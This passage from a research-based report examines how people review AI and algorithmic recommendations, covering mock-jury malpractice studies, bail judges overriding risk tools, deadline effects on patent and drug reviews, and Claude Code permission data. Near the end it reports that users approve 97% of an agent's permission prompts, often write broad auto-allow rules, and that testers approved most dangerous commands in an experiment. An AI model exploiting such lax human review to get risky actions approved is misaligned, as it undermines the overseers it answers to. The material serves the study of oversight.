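Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag than one who had no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the radiologist agreed with an AI that was also wrong, blame did not differ significantly from the case with no AI.

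Learning the AI's error rates made participants much more lenient towards the radiologist in the bleed case. In the cancer case the reductions were only six or seven points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of about 130 people. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes.

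That explanation fits the 50% false-alarm rate better than the 1% rate, which makes the AI look very reliable. Participants who read the 1% figure may have concluded that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see. Both figures also favoured the radiologist. If 95% of the AI's flags were correct, telling the jury so would help the patient's case instead.

The study compares two ways of missing a disease and leaves out false alarms. A radiologist who accepts a false flag orders an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in a lawsuit over brain damage. Agreeing with a flag is therefore safer for radiologists even when they doubt it, so they need a stronger reason to override it. But when the AI clears a scan, a nervous radiologist has a reason to override it and order more tests. Fear of a lawsuit would lead to more follow-up in both cases, but to more agreement with the AI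 only when it flags a scan. Baird told Penn State that this caution harms patients through anxiety and extra tests, and makes healthcare more expensive for everyone.

### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment that varied how the radiologist worked. In it, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner that led to irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag.

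When the radiologist read the scan only once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the result without any AI. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for contradicting the AI, although the figure without AI comes from a separate experiment.

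The experiment can't show that reading twice is better care, because the radiologist reached the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same injury in either case. Participants were judging the process, which was reasonable because their instructions defined the duty of care by the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. Two genuine readings involve more care than one, and participants had no reason to doubt that both were genuine. In a hospital, however, a radiologist might have just clicked "normal" for the first recorded "reading".

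Answering before seeing the AI's result doesn't always prevent mistakes. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up some of their correct answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found that radiologists who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's result considered its advice less useful, but took no longer over the task. Perhaps the first reading made the second one quicker, or perhaps neither was very thorough.

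In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein expects two readings to take longer than one and says each radiology practice must weigh the extra time against the legal protection. He recommends testing whether patients benefit by having radiologists interpret the same cases under different workflows. If two readings caught more planted errors than one, reading twice would be worthwhile whatever the hospital's motive for adopting it. Otherwise, the hospital would have slower approvals and a better defence in court, and its records would still look like those of a hospital with careful reviewers.

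### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

A medical AI may recommend an unusual treatment. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) argue in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that if doctors are liable for departing from standard practice, they will probably be slower to adopt AI and will reject its counterintuitive advice even when it is correct.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's recommendation. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to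 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. Malpractice law is similar in the two countries, but different people decide whether a doctor was careful enough. In the United States, a lay jury usually chooses between medical experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges take a more active part and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. The researchers therefore recruited German physicians to represent court-appointed experts, and members of the public in both countries. After exclusions, the sample included 248 physicians, 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults.

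Participants imagined that the patient had sued and that they were a juror or, if they were physicians, a medical expert. The researchers told them to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The average ratings were:

| | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted nonstandard dose | Rejected nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
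| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose, which went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor had to go against either the AI or normal practice, and in the newer study people rated accepting and rejecting the recommendation about equally. Overriding the AI to give standard care gave the doctor no clear protection, contrary to the worry that the law would punish doctors for following unusual advice.

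German physicians were the most lenient group. They rated accepting a nonstandard dose as highly as accepting a standard one, whereas the public in both countries preferred the standard dose. A legal system that relies on medical experts may therefore be at least as lenient towards doctors who follow AI as one that relies on the public. But the physicians came from four academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lacked the specialist knowledge and courtroom experience of actual court experts. No judges took part, so the study didn't test how a judge would use the expert's opinion.

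The penalty for rejecting a standard dose also fell among US adults, from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies used different survey panels, and the newer one excluded almost half of its US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

The equal ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are also less certain for the physicians than for the public. The physicians' preference for accepting it could plausibly be as large as 0.67 points, close to their 0.72-point preference for accepting standard advice. German physicians might therefore penalise rejecting either kind of advice, which would give doctors there a stronger reason to defer.

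These ratings don't translate directly into verdicts. Every average in the newer study is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. In the brain-bleed study, most people found against the radiologist even when there was no AI.

### The moral crumple zone

The doctors in these cases were free to decide differently, but some reviewers have much less control over the decisions they sign. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when the system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

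One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. One Associated Press report mentioned only at the end that such control rooms were often badly designed.

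Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters. She sees the same danger for the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A clinician who signs hundreds of AI-recommended refusals without time to read the files could be in a similar position.

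Accident histories show that people sometimes blame operators in this way, but not whether the same people would blame them less if they knew how little the operators controlled. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults to read about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were.

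| Role of the AI | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Makes a recommendation that the reviewer can inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checks for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer had less control, which is evidence against the idea that the nearest human always takes most of the blame. But they had read a clear description of who did what, which the public often lacks after a real accident. They still gave a fair amount of responsibility to a reviewer who had taken almost no part in the analysis. Participants rated only the reviewer and the AI, so the study did not measure how much they would have blamed the organisation that arranged the work this way. The AI's abilities and the reviewer's powers changed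 together across the three versions, so it is unclear which mattered.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not learn which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned a person between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility when the person's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. The researchers' analysis linked the difference to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. They had not registered their hypotheses or analyses in advance, which makes the results somewhat less reliable.

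Both papers could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. People may blame a reviewer less when an AI does more of the work, but more when the AI has replaced a human colleague, because they are reluctant to hold a machine responsible. If an AI replaces the analyst who drafted a company's recommendations, people may blame the approver more when a decision goes wrong, even if the approver's job hasn't changed.

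Sharing responsibility with an adviser doesn't necessarily reduce the decision-maker's punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, but punished the person who followed the advice equally in both cases.

### Whether reviewers feel responsible

Reviewers may also check a recommendation because they feel responsible for the result, whether or not anyone would blame them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens this feeling. Its evidence includes a study of self-driving cars, in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. But respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, so the study better supports the claim that trust reduces attention than the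 claim that AI makes people feel less responsible.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much choice people had. The 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility.

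People who had only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had less influence over the crash and understood less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. A reviewer may therefore keep a sense of responsibility with only two options, provided both are real. Participants with one action could reject it but rarely did, and doing nothing wouldn't save the drone. A reviewer who can only approve a recommendation or leave the case unresolved has much the same choice.

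Participants with one option also decided faster and chose correctly more often, because the AI always left the right action available until the last video. An organisation that restricted its reviewers in this way might get good results while the AI was accurate, then find that nobody felt responsible for catching its mistakes. But the experiment measured how people felt after a simulated crash, so it doesn't show whether those who felt less responsible had paid less attention.

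AI doesn't reduce felt responsibility in every setting. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to imagine being on the lending team themselves, participants took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that relying on AI caused more regret than relying on human advice, and that going against what others did added to the regret. In an office where everyone approves the AI's recommendations, a reviewer might therefore worry about overriding one even without the threat of a penalty.

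### From verdicts to behaviour

A hypothetical verdict shows what a reviewer might have reason to fear, but it affects approvals only if reviewers expect such verdicts and change their decisions because of them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested part of this with practising radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw results that they believed came from AI systems, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong.

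In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. A record would make it easier to discover later that a radiologist had contradicted the AI. The table gives the error rates for the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| | Unnecessary follow-up after a false alarm | Cancer missed after a false "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
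| AI results not kept | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

Radiologists agreed with the AI's false alarms more often when the results would stay on file. The difference for missed cancers could have been due to chance. These findings fit a fear of being caught contradicting the AI, but most of the increase in errors appeared even when no record would be kept. Automation bias is a more likely explanation for that part than fear of blame.

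The study is also very small. The analysis covered five radiologists and eight false alarms, or 40 readings per session, so the increase from 80.5% to 86.0% is about two readings. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. Bernstein and colleagues call this lack of real consequences the study's most important limitation. A larger study would be needed to show how much the fear of lawsuits, which clinicians may mention in interviews, changes their decisions.

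Few decisions lead to lawsuits. According to research cited in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the average radiologist faces a claim about once every seven years, or once every 100,000 studies, and most claims never reach trial. Tobia and colleagues note that jury verdicts can still matter, because lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when they negotiate a settlement. But the mock jurors read only a short description, while real jurors hear from experts on both sides.

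Every participant in these medical studies also judged a case that had already gone wrong, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow the AI has to consider how likely harm is. Suppose a doctor thinks that following the AI would harm 10 patients in 100 and overriding it would harm 4. If every harmed patient sued, and juries found against the doctor in 50% of the cases where the doctor had followed the AI and 73% of those where the doctor had overridden it, following would lead to five adverse verdicts and overriding to about three. Overriding would be safer for both the doctor and the patients, even though juries would judge it more harshly when harm occurred.

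None of the mock jurors judged a doctor who waited, so these experiments can't show whether doctors are blamed less for waiting than for deciding. Researchers could test this by adding a version of the brain-bleed case in which the radiologist sees the flag and asks a colleague for a second opinion, and the patient deteriorates before the colleague replies.

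## Natural experiments on judges and on reviewers under deadlines

Natural experiments let researchers study reviewers who have a lot at stake, such as judges who may lose an election if they release the wrong person. The method requires a rule that changes for some cases but not for others.

Suppose a company's AI system starts recommending immediate payment of invoices under $10,000, and same-day approvals of these invoices rise from 50% to 70%. A quiet month could explain some of the rise. If same-day approvals of larger invoices rose from 40% to 45% over the same period, the recommendation probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation, which would be wrong if the company had also hired a clerk for small invoices.

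A researcher could also compare invoices of $9,900 with invoices of $10,100. They are almost alike, but only the smaller ones carry the recommendation, so if approvals drop suddenly at $10,000, the missing recommendation is probably the cause.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money bail to leave jail before trial. In 2011, court officers telephoned judges within 24 hours to describe each case, and the judges decided in a few minutes. The officers could also report the result of a 12-question checklist, which gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that a new charge while another was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate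 (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a new state law from June 2011 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

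Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail before the law. That share then rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. Judges had treated these two groups differently before the law, partly because they heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. The effect of the recommendation is therefore how much the gap between the groups grew after the law.

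| | How much more often judges released defendants just below the line without money bail |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 percentage points |
| After the law | 12.7 percentage points |
| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the level for the first time rather than because of the recommendation. Albright estimated how common this was from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. A "low" label raised release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges reacted to the label in the same way whenever they heard it, they were already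 hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40%.

As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no points on the risk score. A judge could see that they were low risk without any label. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

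An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the increase for borderline cases at 50%, and McKay's article uses that figure. The most recent abstract gives 30–40%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 80% were exact, when that figure depends on less than three months of cases from before the law.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. More than half of Kentucky's initial gain in releases without bail had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges may have returned to their old habits, but Kentucky also replaced the checklist in 2013. An organisation that measured its reviewers' response to a new AI system only in the first few months could be misled.

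A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright measured the judge's first bail decision, and some of the people released without money bail would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

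### Whether blame explains the change

People can see a judge's mistake when someone the judge releases commits a crime, but not when someone the judge jails would have behaved well if released. Albright argues that a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame for the visible mistake from the judge to the legislature that wrote the recommendation.

Suppose a judge fears the blame for a bad release nine times as much as they regret jailing someone needlessly. By the earlier arithmetic on blame, they would set money bail whenever the chance of misconduct was above 10%. If the recommendation halved the blame, that threshold would rise to about 18%.

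Albright's evidence about blame is indirect. Most judges already knew the risk level, and the recommendation followed automatically from it. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made little difference. It made a large difference, so it must have affected judges in some other way. It may have changed how much blame they expected, but nobody measured that.

There are several other ways it could have affected them:

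- The labels came without percentages. A recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants may have told judges that "moderate" was safer than it sounded. This doesn't easily explain the increase among people with no points.
- Overriding required a reason and following did not. The effort was tiny, but judges may also have felt the psychological cost of contradicting a recommendation that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, even with no threat of blame.
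- The recommendation was part of a statute. Judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, which an AI company's recommendation wouldn't command.
- The law ran to about 150 pages and changed other things. In particular, it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out of the analysis.

In the 2024 version, Albright said that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". The latest abstract uses a broader phrase, "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort and habit as well as blame.

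Elections provide a more direct test of fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra deference did little to improve public safety.

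This is good evidence that public scrutiny changes what reviewers do with a recommendation. It is less clear that the recommendation itself mattered, because a judge who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. For reviewers in companies, an audit or a round of redundancies could have a similar effect. An organisation could check for this effect by comparing overrides in the weeks before and after such an event.

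These studies provide little evidence about delay, since the Kentucky judges had to decide during a telephone call. If a recommendation does protect reviewers from blame, a frightened reviewer should approve it sooner than they would make the same decision without it. A slow approval would then suggest that the reviewer doubted the recommendation or didn't expect it to protect them.

### Wrong recommendations in real work

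Researchers can't usually plant errors in court cases, but they can sometimes study real ones instead. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which the sentence recommended by official guidelines was miscalculated. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave, so the judges evidently didn't catch all of the mistakes.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied a similar natural experiment at a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide whether to refer cases for investigation. A tool estimates the risk to the child, but a software fault made it show some workers the wrong score. Decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the hotline introduced it, but workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong.

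In Anthropic's experiment, software testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The call workers did better than that result might suggest. They could probably look up a family's history and notice when the score didn't fit it. They had also made these decisions for years without the tool, whereas a reviewer hired after an AI system arrives may never have learned to do the work without it.

### Judges who override the algorithm

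The Kentucky study shows that judges respond to recommendations, but not whether they were right to follow or override them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

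By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. Researchers can count misconduct among the defendants a judge released, but they can't observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A bank has the same problem when it refuses a loan, because it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

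Angelova and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Which judge a defendant saw was close to random for people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges dealt with similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line reached 14.7%, their estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone.
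2. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores. For those the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%. This gave them the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at different release rates.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge could look skilled simply by releasing fewer people.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

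These are percentages of judges, not of overrides. A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still be right in many individual cases, so the study doesn't show that override accuracy was 10%. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could plausibly be as low as 78%, and the share who did worse than chance could be between about 42% and 97%.

The result depends heavily on extending the line. Without that step, the researchers would have had to allow for every jailed defendant behaving well or every one behaving badly, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line doesn't have to go far, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for both extremes among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87%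 of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Another objection is that the judges may have had different priorities from the algorithm. A judge who tolerates missed court dates to prevent violence would look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. Angelova and colleagues therefore weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also found no sign that the weaker judges gave up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

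### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They also responded similarly to the information the algorithm used, such as age and criminal record. An organisation that rated these judges by how often they overrode the algorithm could not have told which ones were good.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were much less likely to release someone who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

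The better judges also set different conditions for release. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail for defendants with the same risk score, 9 points more likely to impose conditions on drugs and alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm because, if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of these judges may have got better results by helping the people they released rather than by choosing better whom to release.

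The two groups also reacted differently to shocking cases, in which a person was arrested for a homicide or other serious violence while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the four shifts after hearing such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the stricter decisions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants.

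Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright notes that it could also be fear of blame, because a violent crime draws public attention to lenient judges. Showing judges how rare such crimes are might correct an overreaction, but it wouldn't reassure a judge who expects to be publicly blamed if one happens.

These findings would be hard to use in deciding who should be allowed to override recommendations. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that is a poor basis for judging any one person. Although performance was fairly consistent over time, even hundreds of cases per judge generally gave estimates too imprecise to tell reliably how good a judge was. A company with a dozen reviewers and a year of data would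 find this even harder, unless it planted errors to test them.

The algorithm in this city was a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues estimate that a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten about 95% of the judges. Newer AI systems can also read notes and letters that a points system ignores, so reviewers have fewer facts that the system lacks. Reviewers are most likely to add something when they can learn what isn't in the file, for example by speaking to the defendant, but these judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing.

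### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant even when a green one was available. Because the firms introduced the test in different places at different times, the researchers could compare hiring with and without it.

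Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often went against the test hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been using valuable knowledge of their own, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Angelova and colleagues cite the study as a sign that discretion may make hiring decisions less accurate.

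Length of stay doesn't measure how well someone does the job, and a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after six months. Hoffman and colleagues looked at output where they had the data and found no sign that managers were giving up longer stays for better work. The study also compares managers by how often they made exceptions, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who overrides the test only occasionally, for applicants they know well, may be right to do so.

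But experts sometimes have good reasons to override general advice. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. That study was about guidelines rather than AI.

### Patent examiners with less time

None of these studies changed how long reviewers had to decide. For evidence on that, it helps to look at reviews in which no AI was involved. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) asked in a paper's title, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

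A US patent examiner has about 19 hours on average to review an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and writing to the applicant. The Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion reduces the time allowed. An examiner who rises from one of the lower grades to one of the highest has roughly half as much time per application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, which let them compare the same person's work with more and less time.

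After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. They also rejected fewer inventions as obvious, a decision that takes a lot of work to justify. The additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality, judging by what happened when inventors applied for the same patents in Europe and Japan.

Promoted examiners have less time, but they also gain experience, and at higher grades they can sign decisions without a supervisor. The loss of time is still the most likely explanation for the increase in grants, because experience grows gradually, while the increase came with the promotions, including earlier ones that didn't bring the power to sign alone.

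There is a long-running dispute about whether the Patent Office should spend more time on applications. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that most patents are never used or challenged, so it is cheaper to let the courts examine the few that matter. Frakes and Wasserman later replied that the savings from fewer lawsuits and fewer repeated applications would more than pay for the additional examination. This is the same calculation as in the invoice example, with a court case as the cost of a missed error.

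The finding probably applies to AI recommendations where approving is easier than refusing. Patent examiners must justify a rejection, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent. A reviewer who can approve with a click but must write a paragraph to override is in the same position. If approval also required a paragraph, less time might lead to more wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. The study is less informative about very short reviews, because cutting a 20-hour search to 15 hours is different from cutting a two-minute check to 90 seconds.

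### Drug approvals near a deadline

A deadline can affect a decision even when the total time allowed is generous. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines.

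They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates were very imprecise. The true odds ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

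FDA staff disputed the result in a letter to the journal. They said that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the link was not statistically significant in the FDA's own data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and still found a link, though a weaker one. In a 2012 article with different co-authors, Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the original figure of 5.5, but the later work makes the finding harder to dismiss.

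Deadlines might not be the cause of the problems with drugs approved just before them, since difficult cases generally take longer and go wrong more often. But drugs approved just after a deadline took at least as long to review, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have had just as many problems. The 2012 article suggests instead that deadlines interfere with discussion late in the review, when FDA staff would be settling their remaining doubts.

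The FDA can also meet a deadline by declining to approve a drug, so it isn't obvious that time pressure should lead to more approvals. Time pressure may push reviewers of AI recommendations in either direction. Under WISeR's three-day limit, for example, a clinician who runs out of time could confirm the software's refusal or approve payment, and either decision would be recorded as on time. To find out whether the deadline was causing errors, CMS could compare decisions made in the last few hours before it with those made just after it, and have another clinician review both sets without knowing which was which.

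### Suggested dates

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial of suggested, rather than compulsory, completion dates at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency. The agency's analysts decide whether companies have broken environmental rules and propose fines. A case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, or twelve with an extension, so a review that takes too long lets the company off.

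The trial covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. An algorithm calculated a completion date for each stage of each case, and analysts saw the dates for a random selection of cases. Separately, the algorithm chose which cases some analysts received, while managers chose for the others.

Suggested dates raised the share of cases completed on time by about 4 percentage points, and they helped mainly when managers assigned the cases. About 40% of cases were completed on time when managers assigned them, and letting the algorithm assign them lowered that share by about 5 points. Managers had been giving complicated cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm lacked much of what they knew about their staff.

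The trial is relevant to two of the explanations for slow approvals, although the analysts weren't approving AI recommendations. Every case had a named analyst under both systems, so clear responsibility wasn't enough to get cases finished on time. Sharing the work more evenly didn't help either, at least when it meant giving some people cases they weren't ready for. A company with a backlog of AI recommendations might do better to find out who is good at which kind of case before it evens out the workload.

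Neither change affected the size of fines, the number of appeals or their outcomes, so Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the faster work was no less accurate. This suggests that a date can help people organise their work without making them rush. But appeals mostly reveal mistakes that hurt the company, because a company has no reason to complain when an analyst in a hurry overlooks a violation.

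## Records of approvals, waiting times and planted errors in working systems

Companies that use AI agents can record what people approve and how long they take. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and they come from people doing their normal work. But they seldom show which recommendations were wrong, so a company usually also has to test its reviewers to know how well they are doing.

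### What Claude Code's users approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, which list all the steps it will take to complete a task rather than just one command.

Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click without reading, although it says most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rejected plans show that users do read some requests, but a user can reject a plan that contains no mistake. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people typically make most decisions about what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to Claude. A user might reject a sound plan because they wanted a different feature, and they have less reason to refuse a command that follows from a plan they have already accepted.

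The 97% approval rate also covers only the requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. If users wrote rules for all the safe commands, the approval rate would fall even if nobody reviewed requests more carefully.

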